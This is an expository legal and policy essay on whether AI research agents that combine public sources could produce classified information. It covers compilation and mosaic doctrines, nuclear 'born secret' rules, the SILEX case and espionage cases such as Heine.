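Checking a result can be slow even when it is possible. The Hacker News reports that two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that one of the July results was correct, and that HAWK's designers helped verify it. Outsiders who think they have found a military secret cannot expect that kind of help. A government can check a model's answers about nuclear weapons against the real ones, but it has little reason to publish the results.

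None of the published cases described here shows an AI agent reconstructing information that a government has confirmed was classified. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because officials who recognised a secret in an agent's report would usually want to keep quiet.

A case from December 2026 may come closer. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) relays a New York Times report that the two companies' models had found a weakness in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography that could be exploited without a quantum computer. The announcement for Gibson and Laporte's podcast episode *P-256* (2026), apparently about the same discovery, mentions US government agencies and "the general mishandling of a secret". How serious the flaw is remains unclear from these accounts, since Slashdot's headline refers to a "weaker version"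 of the technique, while the podcast presents its episode as an obituary for P-256 itself.

Neither account indicates that the weakness was classified before the models found it. If an agency had already classified it, the models reconstructed a government secret. Otherwise they made a new discovery, and any secrecy came afterwards.

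## When does a collection of unclassified facts become classified?

Under section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's order, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if together they reveal "an additional association or relationship." That association or relationship must meet the order's standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

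Suppose a navy posts the leave dates of its cooks, and all the cooks from one ship are due back on the same morning. Each date is trivial, but a table of them shows when the ship will sail. If the sailing date meets the standards for classification, an official may classify the table. If one cook's notice had read "back in time for sailing", the compilation rule would not apply, because that notice would have revealed the date by itself.

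The rule allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts, but does not make it classified automatically. A table of leave dates, for example, becomes secret only if an authorised official decides that it is, or has already decided so in a classification guide.

### Who produced the compilation

Under the first condition, a compilation must also meet the order's other requirements, including government ownership, control or production. So if a private user's agent compiles a table of the cooks' dates from public pages, an official could classify the navy's own copy of the table but not the user's. Restricted Data can include information that the government does not own, control or produce.

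If a naval analyst runs the same agent on the same pages, the government has produced the table, and an official can classify it even though every line is public. The same applies to a contractor who makes the table for the navy. Contractors with classified work follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), under which the agency that awards a classified contract provides the classification guidance the contractor needs. Good guidance would tell the contractor which combinations of facts to watch for.

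Classification rules are harder to apply to unsolicited work. A company might send NASA a proposal that combines public engineering data in a revealing way. If staff turn down the proposal but believe it would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", then under NASA's *Proprietary information* rule they should explain to the company why it ought to protect the material, unless the explanation would itself be a security risk. NASA (1979) also directs them to have the company treat the proposal "as though classified" while the responsible part of the government prepares an advisory opinion. The wording suggests that NASA did not think it could simply classify a private company's ideas.

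### One hall in 1,024

The compilation rule assumes that officials can tell which facts are harmless. A simple example shows why that is difficult.

A theatre company plans a surprise performance in one of 1,024 village halls. Its fans learn ten facts about the chosen hall: it has a car park, it lies north of the river, it dates from before 1950, and so on. Each fact is true of exactly half the halls, and the facts are independent, so each one halves the number of candidates no matter which others the fans already know. After *k* clues, the number of halls left is

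*N* = 1,024 / 2ᵏ

| Clues known | Halls left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 128 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 7 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

It is hard to say which clue the company should have kept secret. The tenth clue to come out is decisive only because the other nine are already known. If the clues had come out in the opposite order, the one about the car park would have been decisive.

If the company withheld any one clue, two possible halls would remain, and the fans could visit both. To leave at least 100 possible halls, it would have to withhold seven of the ten clues. It could choose the three to publish in 120 ways, all of which would protect the hall equally well.

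Real clues can overlap. Old halls may be less likely to have car parks, for example, so the clues about age and parking would partly repeat each other and the fans would need more clues. Clues can also be wrong. If each of the ten has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The one hall the fans would still end up with would probably be the wrong one.

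### Quist's case for classifying the pieces

Quist, a classification officer at the Oak Ridge nuclear site in Tennessee, argued in *Classification of Compilations of Information* (1991) that officials who feel they must classify a collection of unclassified facts have probably made a mistake earlier. He started from a rule in the Energy Department's classification guides, sometimes called the keystone principle, that nobody may divide classified information into parts that are all unclassified.

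Quist illustrated the principle with a secret photograph cut up like a jigsaw puzzle. At least one piece has to stay secret, because otherwise anyone could collect the pieces and rebuild the photograph. He also reasoned that if every piece is properly unclassified, the assembled picture must be unclassified too. If it turns out to be secret, officials should have classified at least one more piece.

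He also had practical reasons. Money spent on secrecy is wasted if an adversary can gather the same pieces without spying. Classifying something that anyone can assemble also makes the whole system less credible, including the parts that protect real secrets.

The theatre company could follow the keystone principle by withholding one clue, but fans could still narrow the search to two halls. Quist quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, that handles this weakness better. The bulletin concerned production and shipping records that each showed a trivial amount of material but together showed a significant total. The commission's answer was to classify enough of the records that nobody could assemble a revealing number from the rest. The theatre company would have to withhold seven clues to do the same, but one of them, the hall's car park,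 is visible from the road.

Two of Quist's supporting arguments are weaker. In one, he assigned each unclassified item zero damage and reasoned that any number of zeros sums to zero. But damage does not simply add up when facts work in combination. The fans are unsure after nine clues and work out the answer with a tenth, although they would have learned very little from the tenth alone.

Quist also argued that because agencies do not lock up unclassified documents, they do not control the contents closely enough to classify a compilation of them. But under the order, the government can also classify information that it owns or has produced, which includes a list typed by an agency's own staff.

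Quist's remedy works best before anything is published. Under the present order, officials can reclassify information they have declassified and released only with the personal, written approval of their agency head. They must also be able to recover the information without drawing undue attention to it, which is rarely possible once a page has been copied around the internet. They therefore have to foresee the dangerous combinations when they decide what to release.

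Under the later version of *Classification of Compilations of Information*, officials making that decision should assume that anyone who receives the information is highly qualified in the field and thoroughly familiar with everything already released on the subject. Hardly any human reader fits that description. An agent that can read thousands of pages across several fields comes closer, and it may find combinations that no specialist would have thought to look for.

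### What a compiler adds

Quist's objection applied only to what he called true compilations, in which the compiler merely arranges existing information. His examples include a map of land ownership drawn from public records and a table of the distances between a state's cities, neither of which requires knowledge of the subject to produce.

An expert can add substantive information to a collection of facts, as when the editors of a chemistry handbook choose the measurements they trust, or a scientist writing a review article explains which experiments were flawed. Quist accepted that officials could classify such work if the added information was secret in itself or became secret when connected with the existing facts. He regarded this as the ordinary test for any document.

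An agent's report usually contains both clerical compilation and expert judgement. A table of library opening hours is clerical, even if the agent had to write a program to compile it. But if the agent reads 3,000 pages and relies on the 40 it considers trustworthy, it is making the kind of selection Quist counted as expert judgement. A conclusion that appears in none of the sources, such as where a bakery will open its next shop, involves even more judgement. By Quist's analysis, an agency reviewer could approve the opening hours with little thought but would have to examine the selection and the conclusion.

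Quist's distinction between the clerk and the expert depends on expertise being scarce, so it weakens when many people have agents. If anyone can get an agent to select the same facts and draw the same conclusion, the public facts already reveal that conclusion to the kind of reader Quist told officials to imagine. His remedy would then be to classify some of the facts, and classifying the report would achieve little.

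A private agent cannot supply everything that a government compiler can. In guidance that Quist quotes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives two examples of what might make a compilation classified: that it is complete for its purpose, and that it represents an official evaluation. An agent can guess that it has found every warehouse a company owns, but if the company publishes the same list, readers learn that the guess was right.

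Quist was writing about the Reagan administration's 1982 order, which referred only to the damage that information might cause "in the context of other information". He thought this phrase covered associations, such as the link between an ordinary component and a secret project, and he did not object to classifying those. The present order has an explicit compilation rule, so his general ban does not describe current law. But the rule requires an "additional association or relationship", which is close to the exception he allowed.

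### How many missile silos make a secret?

Quist repeats a puzzle that E. Smith published in a journal for classification managers in 1982. The location of one American missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. What is the classification of a list of 23 silos, or of 499?

Unlike the clues about the hall, each silo's location is useful by itself, and 499 locations do not necessarily reveal the last one. The list becomes more useful to an attacker as it grows, so any threshold is arbitrary. If officials drew the line at 250, a list of 249 would be unclassified but almost as dangerous. Two people who each held a list of 249, with no silos in common, could combine them and have all but two of the locations.

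Under the order's compilation rule, what a list reveals beyond its individual entries matters more than its length. A list of all 500 silos, labelled as complete, reveals that there are no others. A list of 23 usually reveals nothing extra, unless the silos are evenly spaced and the pattern shows where the rest must be. The list of 499 is still hard to judge. An official would probably argue that it reveals the layout of the whole force, which no single location does, but would find it hard to explain why a list of 400 would be different.

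Some guides on secure communications equipment treated individual inventory reports as unclassified but a "substantially complete" listing of a site's equipment as classified. Quist asked whether that meant 75% of the equipment, or 85%, 95% or 99%. An employee who picks a figure, or an analyst who lets an AI agent pick one, is making an original classification decision, usually without the authority to do so.

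The Coolidge Committee, a group of former senior defence officials that the Secretary of Defense had set up to examine classification, had already criticised such rules in 1956. It cited the Defense Department's classified compilations as an example of the department's "attempt to do the impossible".

Rules that count items are also hard to apply to information that is already classified. Quist considered a rule under which 100 different Confidential items would together become Secret, on the assumption that one Secret item does as much damage as 100 Confidential ones. But an employee cleared only for Confidential nuclear information might hold one report with 60 such items and another with 50, and would then possess Secret information without having seen a Secret document. Quist thought the rule was sound in theory but probably unworkable. An agent with access to a large Confidential archive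 could collect more than 100 items within minutes.

### The mosaic argument in court

American judges have been more willing than Quist was to accept secrecy for combinations of unclassified facts. The best-known statement of the mosaic argument, that harmless pieces of information can reveal a secret when combined, comes from *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

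Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued officials of the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies, alleging that the NSA had intercepted their international messages without warrants. They could not continue the case without knowing whether it had. The Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny it and invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to keep evidence out of a lawsuit.

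The plaintiffs argued that the bare fact of an interception would reveal nothing about how the NSA worked. Judge Robb called this naive. He reasoned that a foreign organisation might have written to several of the plaintiffs. If it learned which of them the agency had intercepted, it could compare them with the rest and work out which communication circuits the agency was monitoring. He wrote that intelligence work was "more akin to the construction of a mosaic" than to cloak-and-dagger adventure.

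The court gave the Secretary's claim "the utmost deference" and upheld it, even for the NSA's collection of telegrams, about which a Senate committee had already published a great deal. The trial judge had thought that confirming an interception would do no further harm after so much publicity.

Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that his colleagues had accepted the government's statements at face value. He warned that the privilege was becoming "a shield behind which the government may insulate unlawful behavior". The example of the halls supports part of his objection. Any of the ten clues could be the decisive one, so the theatre company could use the mosaic argument to withhold all of them. To assess that claim, a judge would need to know which clues were already public and how many halls were still possible given those clues.

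*Halkin* was about evidence in a lawsuit, and the court did not rule on whether anything was properly classified. The D.C. Circuit addressed that question in *Taylor v. Department of the Army* (1982). In 1980 Jack Taylor, a reporter for The Daily Oklahoman, used the Freedom of Information Act to request readiness ratings for 168 battalions and separate commands, which made up all the Army's major combat units. Each unit had four ratings, for personnel, training, equipment on hand and equipment condition.

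An Army regulation stated that these four ratings were unclassified for a single unit, while the unit's overall rating was at least Confidential. General James Moore told the court that the overall rating typically matched the lowest of the four. The best score was 1, so a unit rated 1, 1, 2 and 3 would usually get a 3 overall. Anyone with the four unclassified ratings could therefore usually work out the classified one, which the keystone principle forbids. The Army maintained that it had meant to leave only the raw data unclassified.

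The appeals court relied on a different regulation, which allowed the Army to classify a compilation if the combination provided an "added factor". Moore explained that the ratings for every battalion would show the combat potential of the entire Army. Another Army regulation gave the formula for combining unit ratings into division ratings. The judges deferred to the Army's view that this was an added factor and ruled against Taylor.

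Quist was not persuaded, because he thought the Army's combat potential followed from the ratings themselves and the compiler had added nothing. In September 1980, about two months after Taylor's request, the Army changed the regulation so that each of the four ratings was at least Confidential even for a single unit, which was the remedy Quist later recommended.

In the third case, the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker organisation, requested the Defense Department's Technical Abstract Bulletins, fortnightly lists of classified and restricted research reports whose individual entries were unclassified. In 1976 a trial judge had ordered the department to release all the unclassified entries in the bulletins' indexes. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, was much more favourable to secrecy in *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987).

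The department argued that a reader of the bulletins could follow the direction of American weapons research. If a subject disappeared from the lists, either the project had ended or it had become so sensitive that its titles were now classified. The Quakers replied that nobody could tell which. The court answered that a foreign intelligence service would still know where to concentrate its spying.

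The judges then considered a problem similar to the silo puzzle. They reasoned that one entry, or even two or three, would do no significant damage, but that at some point the whole picture would become "guessable". They declined to say how many entries that would take and left the judgement to the department.

They still sent the case back to the trial court, because the two sides disagreed about the facts. A department witness implied that 9,083 of the 12,334 entries for 1983 included a summary of the report, but the Quakers' expert thought that very few did. Judge Garth dissented, arguing that if the titles alone were revealing enough to withhold, it made no difference how many entries had summaries. According to Quist, the department had replaced the bulletins with a less detailed publication by the time the trial court reconsidered the case, but the court still refused to release the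 old ones.

The Quakers' expert had also stated that a significant number of the entries appeared in a catalogue available in public libraries. The Third Circuit noted that if the catalogue contained the same entries in the same form and arrangement, "there may be no problem" with releasing them. That remark is the most relevant part of the three decisions for an agent that works from public pages. In all three cases, the government was withholding something it held, so no judge had to decide whether a reader who compiled the same list in a library would have a classified document.

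### The same problem in databases

Computer scientists have studied similar leaks in databases since the 1970s and distinguish between two problems. In the inference problem, a user works out a protected value from values they are allowed to see, as with the Army's overall ratings. In the aggregation problem, a collection is more sensitive than any of its entries, as with the silos.

For example, a botanical garden's payroll database might refuse to show individual salaries but give totals for groups. A user asks for the total pay of all 20 employees and gets £800,000, then asks for the total without the head gardener and gets £752,000. The £48,000 difference is the head gardener's salary. Requiring every total to cover at least ten people would not prevent this, because these totals cover 20 and 19.

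The database could keep a record of each user's questions and refuse the second one, but two colleagues could ask one question each and compare answers. The garden could keep a single record for all users, but the database would then refuse many innocent questions from people who have no connection to each other. Even that would fail if someone could work out the salary from a pay scale posted in the staff room. The garden could also add small random errors to the totals, which would protect the head gardener but make the figures less useful to everyone else.

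The judges in *Taylor* considered a version of the two-colleague problem. The trial judge had pointed out that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. General William Richardson replied that the Army would have discovered this "at a very early stage", because staff would have referred each request to headquarters. Headquarters would in effect have kept the record of questions, which can work when the Army is the only source. But nobody keeps such a record for an agent that reads local newspapers, company accounts and old web pages, and no single office could refuse its last question.

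The remaining option is to withhold or blur some of the facts before publishing them, which is close to Quist's advice. But the database research shows that withholding enough to defeat a determined user makes the database much less useful to ordinary users.

### What agencies tell staff about AI output

The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification across the federal government, issued guidance on AI in March 2026. *ISOO Notice 2026-01* (2026) mainly covers what staff put into AI systems. Staff may not enter classified information into a system connected to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment without the right accreditation. The same ban covers controlled unclassified information, which a law or policy requires the government to protect even though it is not classified.

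The notice treats the Obama administration's order as still in force. It has no rule for marking what an AI system produces and doesn't mention compilations. It does describe "asymmetric open/closed" systems, which can draw on public web data without passing the user's own information, including their questions, to anyone outside. This design would also suit an agent that gathers thousands of public facts for an agency, and an official could classify the result. An analyst whose agent produces something that looks secret would have to use the order's general procedure and refer it to the responsible agency.

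The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), approved that December and amended slightly the next month, warns staff that AI tools may produce "inaccurate, biased, false, or controlled information" and makes them responsible for checking any output they use. If controlled data appears in an answer, staff must follow the department's existing procedures for a spillage, which is the appearance of protected data somewhere it should not be.

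Staff who are unsure whether something they want to enter is classified must first ask a classification specialist. They must also keep their prompts, "whether independent or aggregated", within the limits on what the tool may receive. The compilation problem therefore applies to what staff enter into a tool as well as to what it produces. An employee of the theatre company could ask an outside chatbot ten separate questions, each mentioning one feature of the chosen hall, and together the questions would give the chatbot's provider enough information to identify the hall.

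The policy has no matching instruction about what a series of answers might reveal together. The spillage procedure helps only if an employee recognises that an answer contains something controlled. This is easiest when the answer repeats a marked document and hardest when the agent has worked out something new from public pages. The policy also exempts AI used for basic or applied research and AI that forms part of a national security system, while contractors remain under the department's other rules. Those exemptions probably cover much of the work where an agent is most likely to work out a secret.

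## Is privately produced nuclear weapons information secret from the start?

Unlike the executive order, the Atomic Energy Act can apply to private work. On the traditional reading, if a private user's agent writes a paragraph about the inside of a warhead from public pages, the paragraph is secret as soon as it exists. However, the Energy Department's rules require the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary to decide in writing whether private work is classified, and neither will have made that decision when the agent finishes the paragraph.

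### A definition based on subject

The 1954 Act defines Restricted Data (RD) as "all data concerning" a list of subjects, without mentioning authors, owners or officials. A new idea for a nuclear weapon therefore meets the definition as soon as somebody thinks of it. Quist concludes that the government "has no power to determine that information is RD" and can only declassify it.

Taken literally, the definition covers even a bomb design that could never work, because it does not require the data to be correct. Quist points out that someone without a security clearance could create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it, although the Energy Department's witnesses in 1980 knew of no ban on mere possession. The Act prohibits passing such data to people without authorisation but does not prohibit creating it, so the user of an agent would have most reason to worry when sharing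 the report.

### From the 1946 Act to the 1954 Act

The idea that new nuclear information might need immediate protection is older than the law. In 1940, American physicists began to withhold their own papers on nuclear fission, although a government committee on uranium showed no interest in controlling publication. One of these papers indicated that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got the wrong answer and ignored graphite for the rest of the war. Quist suggests that their weapons effort might have gone very differently if they had seen the American result. The born secret doctrine is based on the assumption that discoveries like this can matter before any official has had time to assess them.

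News of Soviet spying on atomic research in the United States and Canada broke in early 1946, while Congress was debating the first Act. Legislators also worried that the Espionage Act of 1917 was too weak to protect atomic information. The law they passed that August made nearly all atomic information Restricted Data, except what the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish.

By the time Congress passed the new Act in 1954, President Eisenhower had announced his Atoms for Peace initiative, in December 1953, and American companies wanted to build power reactors. Yet the Act barely changed the definition of restricted data. It added the design of weapons to their manufacture and use, and updated some terms. It made larger changes to what officials were expected to release. The 1946 Act had encouraged them to share technical information to advance science. The 1954 Act added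 industrial progress and public understanding as reasons, and required the commission to keep reviewing what it could declassify.

The doctrine therefore stayed the same while officials steadily reduced what it covered. According to the Department of Energy's *Information Classification* (1997), a proposal for new rules, nearly fifty years of declassification had left secrets in only five areas of nuclear technology: weapon design and use, the production of weapons and their materials, one type of fusion research, military reactors, and isotope separation, which includes uranium enrichment. The department considered the field mature and expected most new information to add detail to familiar subjects.

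### How officials decide

The rules that followed that proposal took effect in 1998 and are now Part 1045 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. They apply to any person who generates information that could be Restricted Data. "Person" includes individuals and companies, so the rules cover an agent's user, but the definition does not mention software.

The steps for new information are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI*, where RD stands for Restricted Data and the other initials for related categories:

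1. The information must fit the statutory definition. Officials must also reasonably expect its unauthorised release to cause "undue risk to the common defense and security".
2. The department's director of classification checks that secrecy would not serve a forbidden purpose. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking or inefficiency, spare anyone embarrassment, restrain competition, or hold back facts that concern only health, safety or the environment.
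3. The director considers whether the subject is one that officials presume to be secret or one they presume to be open.
4. The director weighs seven criteria about the harm and benefit of publication.
5. If there is still significant doubt about the need for secrecy, the director cannot classify the information.
6. If a private person generated the information without a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must decide in writing whether it is classified. They cannot delegate this decision.
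7. If the answer is yes, the department announces it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice does not have to give any details.

In the third step, officials presume that general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material are unclassified and that details of the critical steps are Restricted Data. A single report can contain both. An agent that begins with a textbook overview and keeps adding detail could move from the first category to the second without detecting the change.

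Four of the seven criteria concern harm. The director asks whether publication would expose American weapons to countermeasures, help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, help terrorists, or damage foreign relations. Two others concern the benefits of publication, such as better public discussion, economic growth and cheaper government programmes. The last is whether the information is already so widely known, or so "readily apparent to knowledgeable observers", that classifying it would make people doubt the classification system.

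It is unclear how the sixth step fits with the others. Under the rules, the director applies the criteria and the Secretary or Deputy Secretary makes the decision on private work, but the rules list no criteria for that decision. Presumably the director evaluates the information and the Secretary relies on the result.

### When the information is already public

Three provisions deal with publicity, and only one of them is a firm exception.

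| Situation | Effect under the rules |
|---|---|
| New information in a subject that officials had already declassified, and which has spread widely in the open literature | The director may not classify it |
| Other new information that is widely known or obvious to experts | This counts against classification, alongside the other six criteria |
| Restricted Data that somebody has leaked | It stays classified unless officials decide to declassify it |

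The 1997 proposal gives an example of the first situation. Established methods for reprocessing reactor fuel are unclassified, but the department could still classify a major breakthrough in reprocessing if it had not already spread widely. According to Quist, this was a change, because officials had previously understood the Act to bar them from reclassifying Restricted Data after declassifying it.

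Without the rule on leaks, a thief could declassify a warhead design by posting it online.

A synthesis does not fit neatly into any of the three rows, because all of an agent's sources may be in public libraries while the statement it derives from them has never appeared anywhere. The user could argue that a conclusion an ordinary agent can reach from public pages in an afternoon is readily apparent to knowledgeable observers. The director might reply that a conclusion nobody had published in eighty years was not readily apparent. The criterion does not specify how much work an observer may do before a conclusion stops being readily apparent.

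### Private work that the government has classified

The best-documented case is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), a process for enriching uranium, which means raising the proportion of the isotope that reactors and some bombs need. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and the American company USEC bought the rights to evaluate and develop it in 1996. In June 2001 the Department of Energy announced in its *Record of Decision To Classify Certain Elements of the SILEX Process* that the Secretary had classified some of this privately generated information as Restricted Data. The notice is a few sentences long and does not identify the classified elements.

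Officials said SILEX could help enrich uranium for weapons as well as power stations, according to Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001). Steven Aftergood, who wrote the newsletter, called the decision to classify SILEX information the first time in over twenty years that the government had used the Act to classify information from outside government. He also reported that the department had adopted the written-decision rule in response to public interest groups, which had criticised the whole idea of privately generated Restricted Data. An official described the classification process for SILEX as "non-adversarial", and the owners did not contest the decision, so no judge reviewed it.

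Aftergood later described SILEX as the only known case of its kind, but published a correction in Secrecy News after Andrew Weston-Dawkes, the department's director of classification, told him of at least one other. That case involved "an AVLIS-like technology". AVLIS (atomic vapor laser isotope separation) is another laser enrichment method. The correction does not name the company or give a date. The case probably predates SILEX, because the department has had to announce such decisions since 1998 and the first announcement was about SILEX. Bryan Siebert, a former director, recalled that in the early 1970s the government had also treated some laser fusion technology belonging to KMS Fusion, a private company, as classified.

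On other occasions the government asked, and people complied. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Scientific American to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine removed several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies already printed. Bethe was not an outsider working from public sources, since he had worked on the wartime bomb project. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges, another enrichment technology, and they did. Quist knew of only one lawsuit against a private party that refused, the 1979 case against The Progressive magazine.

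In 1972 the commission tried to learn of such work early. It published a notice telling "any person" working on isotope separation to inform it once they had demonstrated a process, so that it could advise them on classification. Reaching these people was feasible when enrichment research required a laboratory and paid staff, but it would be much harder to reach everyone who might ask an AI agent about the subject at home.

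SILEX was also a new invention. Aftergood distinguished such cases from disputes like The Progressive's, in which the government believed that an author had published one of its existing secrets. An agent that reconstructs a government secret falls into the latter group, which affects how well the written-decision rule protects its user.

### Secret at birth or secret by decision?

The first argument for secrecy at birth is that the doctrine rests on the Act, which a department cannot repeal by regulation. The Energy Department accepted this in its 1997 proposal, writing that its procedure "de-emphasizes, but does not abolish" the doctrine and that only Congress could abolish it, by amending the Act. The presumption that new information is Restricted Data until the director rules on it also supports this reading.

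Quist thought the rules misdescribed what officials do. The fifth step implies that the director can choose whether to classify information. In Quist's view, the Act has already classified it, so a director who finds no need for secrecy is immediately declassifying it. He also doubted that the Act allowed officials to release information merely because they had significant doubts about the need for secrecy.

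This case is stronger when an agent reconstructs information that is already secret. The rules define information as "facts, data, or knowledge, as opposed to the medium in which it is contained". An agent that works out warhead dimensions already secret in a government file has therefore produced a new document, but the information in it already existed. Officials could argue that the Secretary has nothing left to decide, because they decided long ago that those dimensions were secret.

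The argument that privately produced information becomes classified only by an official decision rests on the wording of the rules. They define classified nuclear information as information "determined to be" Restricted Data or one of the related categories. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary must determine "whether" private information is classified, so they can find that it is not. Requiring either official to decide personally, and to notify the public, would be odd if the Act had already settled the question. The rule on private work also makes no exception for information the government already holds, so a decision may be necessary even when private work reproduces that information.

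An earlier version of the rule suggests how both views could be partly right. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Privately generated restricted data* (2013) provided that the department "may classify RD which is privately generated". Under that wording, private work is Restricted Data before anyone classifies it. The Act restricts the sharing of Restricted Data without directly calling them classified, which fits this reading reasonably well. A privately written paragraph could therefore be subject to the Act's limits on sharing from the start, even though the department could not treat it as classified until the Secretary had decided.

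Under the current version, the Department of Energy may classify private "information" as Restricted Data, which seems to mean that the information is not restricted until the department decides it is. The new wording is weak evidence of a change in the rule, since the Department of Energy (2018) said it had reworded the section "for clarity".

The argument from the Act is stronger on whether a paragraph is Restricted Data, because the Act outranks the rules. The rules favour the private person on whether the department may treat that person's paragraph as classified without a written decision. No court has settled either point, and the case against The Progressive ended before an appeals court could rule.

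### The first hour of an agent's report

Suppose a private user's agent finishes a report at three o'clock, the user reads it at four, and nobody in the government knows it exists. The two views give different results for different paragraphs of the report.

| Paragraph in the report | If the Act makes it secret at birth | If secrecy requires a decision |
|---|---|---|
| A general account of how enrichment works | Unclassified, because officials have declassified the subject | Unclassified |
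| A detail of a warhead that matches a government secret | Restricted Data since three o'clock | Unclassified in the user's hands until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides, although the government's copy is secret |
| A workable enrichment method that is new to everyone | Restricted Data since three o'clock | Unclassified until the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decides |

The user's position is strongest on the new enrichment method, which resembles SILEX. Silex Systems had worked on its process for nine years before the Secretary classified parts of it, and the official notice described this as a decision to classify, without suggesting that the information had always been secret. The warhead detail is the weakest part of the user's position because officials have already judged it to be secret.

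The user may not know whether a warhead detail produced by an AI agent is correct. An incorrect detail probably wouldn't pose an undue risk, but it would still meet the literal definition of Restricted Data because it concerns the design of an atomic weapon.

The user can write to the director of classification, who tries to answer questions within 60 days. The rules forbid retribution against anyone for asking. The user could also propose that the department declassify the paragraph, but the proposal must describe the information, and only people with official access to nuclear secrets are instructed to send proposals securely. A cautious user would therefore keep the report private and ask how to submit the paragraph before putting any of it in a letter.

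### What happened to the rules in July 2026

On 9 and 13 July 2026, the online Code of Federal Regulations carried a notice that Part 1045 had changed within the previous two weeks. But the rules on private information had not changed. Their text was the same in August, and the Code listed no new section on 13 July.

The likely cause is a plan to give the rules an expiry date. In April 2025 President Trump ordered several agencies to add such dates to their energy regulations, including those issued under the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), published on 29 May, would have added them to 28 parts of its regulations from 13 July. Most would have expired after a year unless the department extended them, but Part 1045 would have had five years because the department counted it among the rules that protect its staff, facilities, materials and information.

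The department had used a fast procedure for uncontroversial changes and had promised to abandon that procedure if it received significant objections. The State Attorneys General (2026) and others objected. The attorneys general argued that the department had not justified using the procedure for a measure that in effect repealed hundreds of regulations. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). An identical proposal was still pending under the ordinary procedure, with no date for a decision.

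If the department adopts that proposal and later lets Part 1045 expire, the Act's definition of Restricted Data will remain in force, but the criteria, the public notice, and the requirement for a written decision by the Secretary or Deputy Secretary will lapse. Private authors will then lose their best argument that their work is not secret from the start.

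## How have American courts treated people who combined public sources?

American courts have ruled in at least two cases on people who compiled defence information from largely open sources, with opposite results. In 1945 an appeals court reversed the Espionage Act conviction of Heine, a car company manager who had sent Germany reports on American aircraft production. In 1979 a trial judge stopped The Progressive from publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb, after the government sought to block it under the Atomic Energy Act.

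### What counts as defence information

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to send a foreign government information "relating to the national defense" with intent or reason to believe that it will be used to injure the United States or to help any foreign nation. Read broadly, the quoted phrase could cover much ordinary information. The U.S. Supreme Court defined it in *Gorin v. United States* (1941).

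Gorin, a Soviet agent, paid a civilian investigator named Salich for the contents of more than fifty reports held by Naval Intelligence in San Pedro, California. Most of the reports described the movements of Japanese officials and private citizens on the west coast. A jury convicted both men. On appeal, they argued that the Espionage Act covered only the places and things it listed, such as ships and forts, because otherwise a jury could convict someone over a harmless report on crop yields.

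The Court disagreed. It defined national defence as the military and naval establishments and "the related activities of national preparedness", and left juries to decide whether particular information fits. It found that the Act was not too vague because prosecutors must prove bad faith. The Court thought a person could hardly intend to give a foreign government an advantage where there is "no occasion for secrecy", as with reports the military has published. It described the crime as obtaining or supplying "guarded information".

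Gorin's material came from the Navy's own files, so the Court did not have to consider someone who worked from public sources.

### Heine's reports on aircraft

Heine was born in Germany, became an American citizen in 1920 and worked for Ford and Chrysler in several countries. When he returned to the United States in May 1940, Volkswagen asked him to find out what he could about the American car and aviation industries. He sent his reports through addresses in New York and Lima, Peru, apparently to avoid detection.

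He drew on magazines, newspapers, technical catalogues and handbooks. He also wrote to aircraft manufacturers, talked to one or two factory employees and questioned attendants at the New York World's Fair. From these sources he compiled information on the types and numbers of aircraft in production, companies' planned output, and the location, capacity and workforce of the factories.

In *United States v. Heine* (1945), Judge Learned Hand wrote for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. He found that the information at issue came from sources "lawfully accessible to anyone" willing to find, sift and collate it. Research agents also find, sift and collate public information.

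Hand accepted that Heine had collected the information so that Germany would know about American defences if war came. He still reversed the espionage conviction, in four steps:

1. The Act forbids helping any foreign nation, even an ally. If it covered everything useful in war, it would be a crime to send a railway map to a British subject.
2. Under *Gorin*, people may pass on what the armed services have published. Hand saw no rational difference between that and what the services had "never thought it necessary to withhold".
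3. If it is lawful to publish facts throughout the United States, it is lawful to send them abroad.
4. It made no difference that Heine had "combed it out, arranged it and compressed it into convenient form". The Act was aimed at the substance of forbidden information, and making lawful information easier to use was not a crime.

The court upheld Heine's conviction on another count, conspiracy to act for a foreign government without registering. Someone who runs a research agent for a foreign state without registering could face a similar charge, even if every fact in the agent's report is free to share.

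In 1946 the Supreme Court declined to review the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Heine* (1945), and later judges have kept *Heine*'s emphasis on what the government tries to protect. In *United States v. Rosenberg* (1952), the Second Circuit said the Espionage Act did not apply to information that the armed forces "had consented to have made public". In *United States v. Campa* (2008), another appeals court referred to what the government "has endeavored to keep from the public".

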